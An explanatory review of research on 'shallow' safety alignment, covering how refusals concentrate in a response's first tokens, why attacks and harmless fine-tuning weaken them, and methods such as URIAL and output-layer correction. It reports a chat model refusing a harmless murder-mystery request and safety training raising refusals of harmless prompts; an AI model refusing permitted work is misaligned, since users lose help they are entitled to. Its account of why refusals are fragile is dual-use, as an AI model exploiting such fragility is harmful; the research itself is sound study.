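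*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens at each position that a Llama base model rated as more probable than an aligned model did. For ordinary instructions, it found 30 such tokens at the first three positions and 25 from about the fifteenth onwards, a much gentler decline than the one in base rank. Many of these tokens had nothing to do with harm, and the paper concludes that safety training changes preferences about style and structure across the whole vocabulary. But it compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the aligned model of the earlier Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from pretraining.

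## Refusals and the first few tokens

Refusals are far more uniform than ordinary chat answers, where shifted tokens include greetings, list openers and contrast words in many combinations. When Llama-2-7B-Chat answered the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The aligned version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

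Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training works mostly by making the model begin with these stock openings. They introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens of a response, just enough to start a refusal. In this research, "safety" means only that a model refuses harmful requests.

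### Divergence along a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues paired each request in the HEx-PHI benchmark with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests. At each token of these answers, they computed the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports a divergence of about 1.8 at the start and about 0.5 further on for the newer Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark.

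A late value of 0.5 is close to the 0.56 at the full stop in the Australia example, where the two models would often continue differently when sampled. "Shallow" therefore means that the change is concentrated at the start, with a smaller but not negligible change later.

Neither model generated these answers, which affects what the curve means. At the first position, both models have only the request as context, and the aligned model strongly favours a refusal. Fifty tokens in, the context also includes the harmful text so far, and a low divergence means that the two models predict similar continuations of it. If Qi and colleagues had replayed the aligned model's own refusals, as Lin and colleagues did with chat answers, a low divergence at position 50 would have meant only that the base model can continue a refusal, which they tested separately.

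### Starting a base model with a refusal

Qi and colleagues put a short refusal phrase at the start of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether each finished answer was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers for three of the five phrases.

| Start of the answer | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 68.6% | 85.4% |
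| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any fixed opening, the aligned Llama model gave no harmful answers and the aligned Gemma model gave them 2.1% of the time. The longest phrase in the table therefore brings the base models' rates of harmful answers close to those of their aligned versions. Pretraining text presumably contains many refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply.

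"I apologize" works less well, probably because it can still lead into an answer, as in an apology for a delay. Adding "but I cannot" rules out most such continuations, so the effect seems to depend on how firmly the opening commits the response to a refusal.

The experiment also doesn't test the harder part of the task, deciding which requests to refuse, because Qi and colleagues supplied the refusal phrase only after harmful requests. A model that began every answer with that phrase would be harmless but useless. An aligned model adds a choice between refusing and helping at the first token, and the experiment shows only that the base model can complete a refusal once something else has made that choice. Nudging, in which a small aligned model supplies words where a large base model is uncertain, can use the same ability.

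### Why a shallow change can look like a complete one

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For a harmful answer with tokens $h_1, h_2, \dots$ to a request $q$,

$$P(h \mid q) = P(h_1 \mid q) \times P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid q, h_1).$$

If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely. The model will then pass an ordinary safety test, even though its predictions after the first token haven't changed.

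This kind of safety is fragile. Qi and colleagues argue that it helps explain why several known attacks on aligned models succeed, and why further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals.

### Three explanations

Qi and colleagues explain the concentration by arguing that neither stage of alignment trains a model to stop partway through a harmful response. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example responses, and they don't naturally write ones that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

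Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the published version of the paper on incomplete learning, instead give an explanation based on the training signal. Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. They argue that the gradient is strong at early positions and weakens at later ones, so safety training remains incomplete at the later positions. The preprint gives two reasons for this difference. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradient. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights used to produce them receive a signal from many terms of the loss.

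The second reason is hard to accept as it stands, because a language model of this type uses the same weights at every position. A large training update from the first token also changes the weights that predict the fiftieth, so something else must keep the change from carrying over to later tokens.

The paper's evidence includes its counts of tokens that the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does, which it calls "base-favoured tokens". On harmful requests the counts were higher than on ordinary instructions, at 45 for the first three positions and 35 from about the fifteenth onwards. Bach and colleagues read such tokens as signs of unfinished training. But a token also becomes base-favoured when alignment successfully lowers its probability, so a high count could equally mean that training changed a lot. (The mismatch between the two Llama versions makes the counts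 harder still to interpret.)

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun "autoregressive consistency". They argue that, because of this tendency, the base model already assigns high probability to the later tokens of a refusal once it has started, so training on those tokens has little to correct.

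The gradient of the fine-tuning loss makes this concrete. Let $z_v$ be the model's raw score for token $v$, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. For a training token $o_t$ that follows the text $x_t$,

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log P(o_t \mid x_t))}{\partial z_v} = P(v \mid x_t) - \mathbb{1}[v = o_t],$$

where the last term is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for every other. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a refusal, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.99. If it gives "cannot" a probability of 0.99 after "I apologize, but I", the push is only 0.01.

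Lyu and colleagues assume that, beyond some position, the base model gives every actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$. Under this assumption, they prove that later positions contribute little to the gradient, both in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The distributions at those positions therefore stay close to the base model's.

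The measured probabilities are much lower than the theorem requires. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the probability that the base models of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues say this supports a softer version of their assumption, since 0.5 is high for open-ended text. But at $\epsilon = 0.5$ their bound on the gradient is looser than a limit that holds for any model, so it rules nothing out. The theorem also restricts how far training may move the weights, and that restriction alone would help keep later predictions near the base model's.

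A weaker version of their idea still holds. Averaged over many examples, the gradient on a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus how often the token comes next in the training data. If the base model gives "request" a probability of 0.5 after "I cannot fulfill your", and half the refusals in the data continue that way, the gradients from different examples cancel. The average gradient on later tokens can therefore be small even when the base model is uncertain of them, as long as it predicts refusals about as well as the training data allow.

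These explanations lead to different predictions. If the order of tokens in the loss were enough to weaken the signal, the effect of training should fade along a response regardless of its content. If the signal weakens because the base model already predicts the later tokens, training on text to which that model assigns low probability should change later positions too.

### Making the change deeper

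Qi and colleagues ran an experiment that is relevant to this disagreement, though they designed it as a remedy. They wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a refusal follows the opening of a harmful answer. In half of the training cases the refusal came first, as usual, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mixture of these examples and ordinary instructions with the model's original answers, which were meant to keep its other behaviour the same.

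Divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers became much larger, even though only the data had changed and the loss was still the usual next-token loss. This counts against the order of tokens as the main cause. It fits the other two explanations, because a base model would assign low probability to a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer, and people would not normally write one.

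The deeper change also made the model more robust to attacks. The success rate of one type of attack fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, while that of another fell only from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. The model's win rate in a general comparison with an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a small loss in helpfulness.

Their other remedy protects the first tokens during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual gradient at each position by a weight,

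$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (P_\theta / P_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}},$$

where $P_\theta$ and $P_{\text{aligned}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original aligned model give to the training token. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 at the third position and about 0.89 at the tenth, so the opening stays close to the original model while the rest of the answer can adapt.

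Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the per-token weights, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model's summaries scored nearly as well (50.1 instead of 51.7). The weights reduced performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so shallow alignment doesn't make every model equally easy to disturb.

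Bach and colleagues consider safety training incomplete, and they tried to complete it while the model was writing by lowering the scores of base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores. This pushes the aligned model further from the base model in the direction it had already moved. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, the change cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 47.5% to 0.2% and raised the KL divergence to about 10 at the start and 6 later on. Exaggerating the effect of alignment evidently makes the model safer, but it would do so even if the original training had been complete.

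They then built a similar penalty into further training, so that developers don't have to run two models at once. This cut the success rate of a stronger version of the attack from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed by less than one point for both models.

### Position or token

A refusal usually starts at the first position and uses a small set of words, so high divergence there could come from either the position or the words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model can lose through safety training.

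In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, answered 500 harmful requests. At each token position, its distribution was compared with that of an identical copy given an added instruction steering it towards refusal. The divergence between the two distributions, measured with a symmetric form of KL, rose sharply within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30.

To find the effect of the tokens themselves, Fu and colleagues took the ten tokens with the highest average divergence and split each average into the part typical of the positions where the token occurred and the remainder. The remainder was the larger part for openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and for layout markers such as "Title" and the asterisks that begin bold text, so divergence at these tokens is much higher than their positions alone would predict.

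Some of that excess comes from choosing the ten highest tokens, which would produce large remainders even if token identity mattered only a little. The pattern still makes sense, because a model writes "Sure" when it is about to comply, which is where the copy with the instruction would refuse. "Title" also fits, since a model that starts with a title is already writing the requested text. On this reading, the word marks the point where the model complies or refuses, and position matters mainly because that point usually comes early.

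The comparison covers a single small model with and without an instruction, so it shows the effect of a prompt, not of training from a base model. Fu and colleagues also tested a version fine-tuned on refusals the model itself had written. It moved closer to the instructed copy at several openers but much less at layout markers and spelling variants of the openers, and a gap remained even at the earliest positions. They attribute this to the fine-tuning loss, which weights every token equally and so dilutes the signal from the few that determine whether the model refuses or complies. Bach and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that the same loss concentrates its signal on early positions. Both can be partly right if fine-tuning changes the opening most but not enough to match the instructed copy.

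### When the decision comes later

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the decision to comply or refuse to later in the reply. Their models first write a short assessment of what the user intends, then a line stating the decision, and then the answer. They trained two aligned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on long conversations with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the reward depends on whether the decision in the last turn matches the known nature of the conversation.

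When the trained and untrained models were given the same prompt, which asks for this format, the divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. It was not concentrated in the first few tokens. When given the prompt, both models differed sharply from the original model without it, from the first token to the last, because the prompt changes what a reply looks like.

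Other tests also suggest that the decision line matters. Removing it while keeping the assessment reduced safety more than any other change Ma and colleagues tried. Removing the assessment had a much smaller effect. Even before training, a model forced to write "REFUSE" on that line always gave a safe reply, much as a base model usually does after "I apologize, but I cannot". The Llama model's average safety score rose from 59.9% to 66.3% with the prompt alone and to 90.4% after training. Refusals of harmless requests also increased, on one test from 10.0% to 20.4%.

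The divergence does not always fade after a decision. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with rewards for identifying harmful intent in the reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving useful advice along with a refusal. The KL divergence from the model before safety training stayed high throughout the response on safety data, but stayed low on general data.

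Because the rewards cover the whole response, one would expect a long-lasting change. The method probably also explains the low divergence on general data. Sun and colleagues trained on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks at the same time as safety. When the safety gradient conflicted with the reasoning gradient, they subtracted the component of the safety gradient that opposed the reasoning gradient. To a first approximation, the remaining safety update doesn't affect reasoning.

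The safety tests are better evidence of deeper safety than a sustained divergence, which would also appear if the model had merely learned a new way of writing refusals. On these tests, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The model also refused 22.3% of harmless test prompts, up from 4.7%, even with extra training against needless refusals.

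The changes are therefore concentrated in the first few tokens because of particular training methods, mainly those that teach a model to open with a stock refusal, and not because of safety itself. Qi and colleagues extended the change further into the response by altering the data, Ma and colleagues moved its peak by altering the format, and Sun and colleagues spread it along the response with their rewards. Only Qi and colleagues and Bach and colleagues compared aligned models with pretrained base models, so the sizes of the divergences are not comparable across these studies. In most of the experiments, though, a few tokens that commit the model to refusing or helping have a large effect on everything after them. Where those tokens fall depends on how developers train the model to respond.

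## Imitating an aligned model with a prompt or a new output layer

If alignment mostly teaches a model how to open an answer, lay it out and decline a request, a base model should be able to imitate much of that behaviour without the full training. Researchers have tried to produce it with a page of examples, a correction to the model's last layer and a few hand-written rules. In these experiments, unlike in the token counts, the base model writes whole answers of its own, so an early mistake affects the rest of the answer.

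### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues used their findings about shifted tokens to design a prompt called URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". In-context alignment uses a prompt to make a base model behave like an assistant without changing its weights. The URIAL prompt looks like a document that lists conversations between a user and an AI assistant. The new question goes last, under the same heading as the earlier questions, and the base model continues the document by writing the answer.

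The document opens with a system prompt adapted from the one for Llama 2's chat model. It explains the document's layout, asks for helpful, honest and well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and allows the assistant to decline to discuss controversial topics. Three examples follow. One user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, another is a detective who wants a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights, and the third asks for common types of renewable energy. The whole prompt has 1,011 tokens, or 671 words.

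"Restyled" in the name refers to the answers. An ordinary training example might answer the energy question with a bare list of names. URIAL's answer opens with a greeting, explains each energy source in a numbered list, and ends with a short summary and an offer of more help. The answer about the friend begins with an apology, continues with "However, I cannot assist", suggests alternatives, and closes with a sentence starting with "Remember". Most of these words are on Lin and colleagues' lists of frequently shifted tokens, so the prompt contains examples of the vocabulary that chat training makes more likely.

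### Scores from a GPT-4 judge

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on just-eval-instruct, the same 1,000 prompts they used for their token comparison. GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to the 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average of the six ratings. "No examples" means the base model received only the question under a heading.

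| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (Llama-2-7b-chat) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (Mistral-7B-Instruct) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Llama-2-70b-chat) |

Style accounts for part of the gain. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with examples in a plain style, and 3.72 when software picked the examples closest to each question from a collection of 800,000. URIAL used the same three examples every time and beat the closest-match method by 0.6. But neither alternative had a system prompt asking for harmless answers, and both scored about 2 on safety, compared with 4.29 for URIAL. On the other five ratings, URIAL's lead over the closest-match method is 0.3.

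The safety rating also accounts for nearly all of URIAL's deficit on Llama 2 7B. Without it, URIAL scores 4.34 and the chat model 4.36. With eight examples instead of three, including an extra one about safety, URIAL's safety score rose to 4.97, while its other five ratings fell slightly. Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 on safety with the renewable energy example alone, so the larger model apparently didn't need an example of a refusal.

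URIAL beat two of the aligned models by small margins, and human raters mostly saw no difference. On a sample of 100 requests, they called the two answers equally good in 71% of comparisons on Mistral 7B and 75% on Llama 2 70B. In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the aligned model. This is better evidence that URIAL matched these models on this test than that it beat them.

Lin and colleagues report that people approved 94.1% of GPT-4's explanations for its ratings, but one of their own examples shows a weakness in those ratings. When a user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70b-chat refused, saying it could not promote harmful activities. Llama 2 70B with URIAL gave ten ideas, and GPT-4 rated them 5 for both helpfulness and depth, praising ten "unique" twists. Six of the ten are the same sentence with a different ending, in which the killer turns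 out to be someone thought dead, a victim, a witness and so on. One idea is that the killer is a suspect, which is hardly a twist. The URIAL answer is clearly better than the refusal, but a judge that rates a repetitive numbered list this highly will tend to overrate a method that teaches models to write numbered lists.

### A harder test of instruction following

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up request, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the nine comparisons.

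| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Aligned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Aligned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The aligned model had the higher average in all nine comparisons. The base model with URIAL scored higher on the first answer only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the two models for which Lin and colleagues had reported that it did better. URIAL lost its lead between the two Mistral versions, as the aligned model's first-answer score rose by 0.75 points and the score of the base model with URIAL fell by 0.5. URIAL's early success may therefore be due as much to how lightly developers aligned some models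 in 2023 as to how little alignment can add.

The gap also depends on the subject. Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL scored 9.00 on humanities questions, close to the aligned model's 9.80, but it scored 3.25 against 6.50 in mathematics and 4.35 against 6.40 in coding. Lin and colleagues had warned that coding and mathematics might still need fine-tuning. But the gap averaged over the nine models was widest in writing, so showing a model how to answer in a certain style isn't always enough, even for the tasks that depend most on style.

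URIAL was weakest on follow-up requests, partly because the examples in its prompt all stop after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three new two-exchange examples to the original prompt instead gave 6.71, still a point below the aligned model. Extending URIAL's examples helped Mistral 7B v0.2 much less, only returning it to 5.68, its score with no prompt.

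When Zhao and colleagues added examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 requests and answers generated by GPT-4 Turbo, first-answer scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing the extra examples by trial worked better. They tested 100 candidates as a fourth example for Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one that gave the highest MT-Bench score, which raised the first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more, found in a similar way, raised it to 7.81. These gains partly reflect selection on MT-Bench itself, and they were less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark not used in the search.

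### Which parts of the prompt matter

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt the base model was using. Removing the system prompt's rules made little difference to the scores. They then changed how the three examples paired questions with answers. The table gives the first-answer scores of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 |
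| Answers without questions | 6.83 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.69 |
| Answers from another category of request | 3.73 |
| Correct questions and answers | 6.95 |

Examples containing only answers gave most of the benefit, which fits the idea that the examples show the model a style. Examples that paired questions with the wrong answers were worse than no examples, presumably because the base model continues the pattern and writes an answer that doesn't fit its question. So the content of the examples also matters, but mostly because it shows that an answer should address the question above it.

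The base model also did surprisingly well with no examples. Zhao and colleagues traced this to URIAL's decoding settings, which were greedy decoding and a repetition penalty that makes tokens already in the text less likely. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Its score without examples depended heavily on the temperature, while the aligned version scored about the same under every setting they tried.

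Sampling can hurt a base model even when its top tokens are good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance at each token of drawing one that spoils the answer. It will get through 100 tokens without such a draw only about 13% of the time. If alignment cuts the chance to 0.1%, that rises to about 90%. The top token could be the same in both models at every position, so all 100 positions would count as unshifted, even though alignment had made the model much more reliable under sampling. Greedy decoding would hide this benefit.

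In-context alignment and fine-tuning also change token probabilities differently. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the base Mistral 7B v0.2 and three modified versions of it at each token of 25 answers from SkillMix. With the URIAL prompt, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and then fell almost to zero. As in the replayed chat answers, the base model then follows the text already written.

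Fine-tuning on only three SkillMix examples produced a larger average divergence that never fell to zero, and fine-tuning on all 4,000 produced an even larger one. URIAL's changes are therefore even more concentrated at the start of an answer than those made by fine-tuning. Nudging can be applied at any point in an answer, and Fei and colleagues compare it directly with URIAL.

A larger divergence did not always mean better answers. On Mistral 7B v0.2, putting examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on the same number of examples gave nearly identical first-answer scores up to 50 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt was better for 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match it. But fine-tuning also improved follow-up answers, even though every SkillMix example has only one exchange. Putting the same examples in a prompt made follow-up answers worse than using no examples.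 Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model overfits to the style of the examples in its prompt, while fine-tuning generalizes further from the same data.

### Why aligned answers look less varied

Alignment also makes a model's answers to the same question more alike, which replaying a single answer can't show. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) examined whether this loss of variety is also a loss of information. They drew five answers to each question from each of Llama 2 7B, the same model with URIAL, and Llama-2-7b-chat. They used 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA training data.

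They measured the similarity of two answers by reducing each to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out very common words, and dividing the number of shared stems by the number in either answer:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two answers with 100 stems each, 50 of them shared, have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. On the controversial questions, the average similarity between answers was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 for the base model with URIAL, and 0.36 for the chat model. By this measure alone, the chat model has lost much of the base model's variety.

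The chat model's answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words against the base model's 37. Lake and colleagues found that one chat model answer often covered what the base model spread over several. On the controversial questions, most base model answers took one side, whereas the chat model mainly presented both. They describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where the variety appears across repeated answers, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer sets out the range of views. Both terms come from earlier work.

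The words most likely to introduce a second view, such as "However" and "Additionally", are among the tokens that shift most often. A few shifted tokens could therefore account for a large change in what an answer covers.

To check what the chat model had dropped, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 how helpful each base model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer already contained. Base model answers with content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, and some were not real answers. They conclude that alignment mostly filtered out poor material and combined the rest.

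The evidence for these questions is reasonable but limited. GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage, and five samples could easily miss a rare but useful point of view. Lake and colleagues warn against assuming that aligned models handle diverse views well where more is at stake. Their study also can't detect perspectives missing from the base model.

### How closely a prompted base model can match

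Lake and colleagues then asked the opposite question, whether the chat model's answers contain anything that a base model couldn't produce. They assumed that if a prompt can consistently bring out an ability, the model already has it. For each question, they drew five answers from the prompted base model and measured how similar the closest one was to a given chat model answer. They averaged this similarity over all the questions and compared it with the average similarity between two of the chat model's own answers to the same question.

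Examples answered by the chat model brought the base model closer to it than URIAL's human-written examples did, and examples chosen for their similarity to the question brought the two models closer still. The closest match came from a prompt that also included GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the question being tested. With this prompt, Llama 2 7B reached 0.33 on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 for the chat model, and 0.31 on the controversial questions, compared with 0.36.

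The summary gave the base model the gist of the chat model's answer, so the experiment shows only that the base model can write up given content in the chat model's style, not that it would have chosen the same content. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the best of the base model's five attempts against an average for the chat model. Picking the best of five would make two chat model answers look more alike too.

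The match does hold for style. GPT-4 rated 30 of the best-prompted answers from each set on a scale where 1 meant similar content in a different format and 2 meant similar content and format. The ratings averaged 1.73 on the open-ended questions and 1.40 on the controversial ones. Lake and colleagues read their results as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The results fit the hypothesis but don't cover mathematics or coding, where URIAL scored lowest on average in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

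### Correcting only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, replaced the prompt with a very restricted kind of training. Most of a language model's layers, which they call the backbone, turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of numbers $f(x_t)$. The last layer, a matrix $W$ with one row per token in the vocabulary, turns that list into a raw score for every token:

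$$z_t = W f(x_t).$$

The model then converts these scores into the next-token distribution. Chen and colleagues left the base model's backbone $f_b$ and output layer $W_b$ as they were and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the output layer:

$$\hat z_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t).$$

They trained the correction by distillation, which means teaching one model to reproduce the probabilities of another. The corrected base model and the aligned model read the same text, and training lowers the KL divergence between their distributions, added up over all positions:

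$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{align}} \,\|\, \hat P_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\hat P_{\text{base}}$ is the corrected model's distribution and each term compares the two models after the text $x_t$. Chen and colleagues avoided ordinary fine-tuning on outside examples because it could add knowledge that the aligned model never had.

The correction to a token's score depends on the text only through numbers the base model has already computed. It can learn to raise the score of "To" when those numbers indicate the start of an answer, but it can't make the backbone extract more information from the question or work out a sum. Chen and colleagues call whatever this correction can capture "superficial knowledge", though it's debatable whether the output layer is the right boundary for it.

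The experiments used two sizes of Llama 2 and four benchmarks. GSM8K has math word problems, ToxiGen tests for toxic language, AdvBench has harmful requests, and TruthfulQA checks whether answers are both true and informative. In the table, lower scores are better for ToxiGen and AdvBench.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | ToxiGen toxicity | AdvBench harmful answers | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
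| 7B base | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 7B base with URIAL | 0.049 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 7B base with corrected output layer | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 7B chat | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 13B base | 0.066 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 13B base with URIAL | 0.177 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 13B base with corrected output layer | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 13B chat | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

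The corrected base models fully matched the chat models on safety and toxicity. This fits the finding that a base model can finish a refusal once it has begun. The correction can raise the score of a refusal's first word, and evidently does so selectively, since the same model also solves word problems. Chen and colleagues did not check how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

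On GSM8K, the correction recovered about 53% of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62% at 13B. On TruthfulQA, the corrected model nearly matched the chat model at 7B but scored 0.16 lower at 13B. The test had only 100 questions, so these gaps amount to two and sixteen answers.

The comparison with URIAL gives the correction an advantage, because Chen and colleagues trained the correction on about 3,000 questions from the same four benchmarks they used to test it, though the test questions were different. URIAL's three examples are not tied to any particular benchmark. Some of the correction's lead could therefore come from learning the format that suits each test.

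The correction also closed part of the gap between base and aligned versions of other models, but the share varied. On Mistral 7B v0.3, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.224 to 0.277, only a quarter of the way to the aligned model's 0.440. It raised a small Qwen base model from 0.638 to 0.670, compared with 0.723 for the aligned version. URIAL failed on Qwen because the model often produced the end marker immediately instead of answering. How much of alignment a simple method can recover evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

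Chen and colleagues found that, after the correction, the KL divergence from the aligned model was close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, where the original gap had been largest. A smaller divergence remained later in the answers. Because a change of style can't fix these later differences, they may matter more than the falling curves of Lin and colleagues might suggest.

### The bakery problem

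One GSM8K question provides an example of this remaining difference. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 per dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 per dozen. The task is to find the total cost, which is $694.

The base model adds the three prices, ignores the quantities and gets $203. The chat model begins with "To find the total cost", works out $204, $160 and $330 in a numbered list, and adds them correctly to get $694. The base model with the corrected output layer also begins with "To find the total cost". It works out the same three amounts, each on its own line, and writes "Therefore" before the sum, but it gives the total as $894 instead of $694.

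The correction taught the model to lay out the steps, which fixed the base model's original mistake about quantities but not the addition. Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the first digit of the total is a single token. Chen and colleagues ran the chat model's answer through the base model, which ranked "8" first for that token where the chat model had written "6". Most of the fifteen disagreements they list for this answer concern wording or layout, such as "To" in place of a heading mark.

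To write the first digit correctly, the model needs the sum of the hundreds before it writes anything. The backbone has to compute this sum from numbers earlier in the text. If its output doesn't contain the sum, no fixed matrix applied afterwards can supply it. A general preference for "6" over "8" would help here but cause errors in the next problem. One example can't rule out that the backbone had the right sum in a form the correction didn't learn to use.

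In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the corrected model makes a reading error rather than an arithmetic one. The question is how far James runs in a week if he does 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The model correctly plans to multiply the number of sprints per week by their length, but it takes that number to be 3 instead of 9, so it gets 180 metres instead of 540. Its answer has the form of careful reasoning but leaves out the step of multiplying the sprints per session by the sessions per week.

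### Corrections that transfer, and rules with no training

Chen and colleagues also built a version of the correction that doesn't use the backbone's output at all. It takes only the base model's highest token scores and predicts from them how much the aligned model's scores will differ:

$$z^{\text{align}}_t - z^{\text{base}}_t = W_{\text{trans}} \cdot \text{top}_k(z^{\text{base}}_t),$$

where $\text{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, so a correction learned on a small model can work on a larger one.

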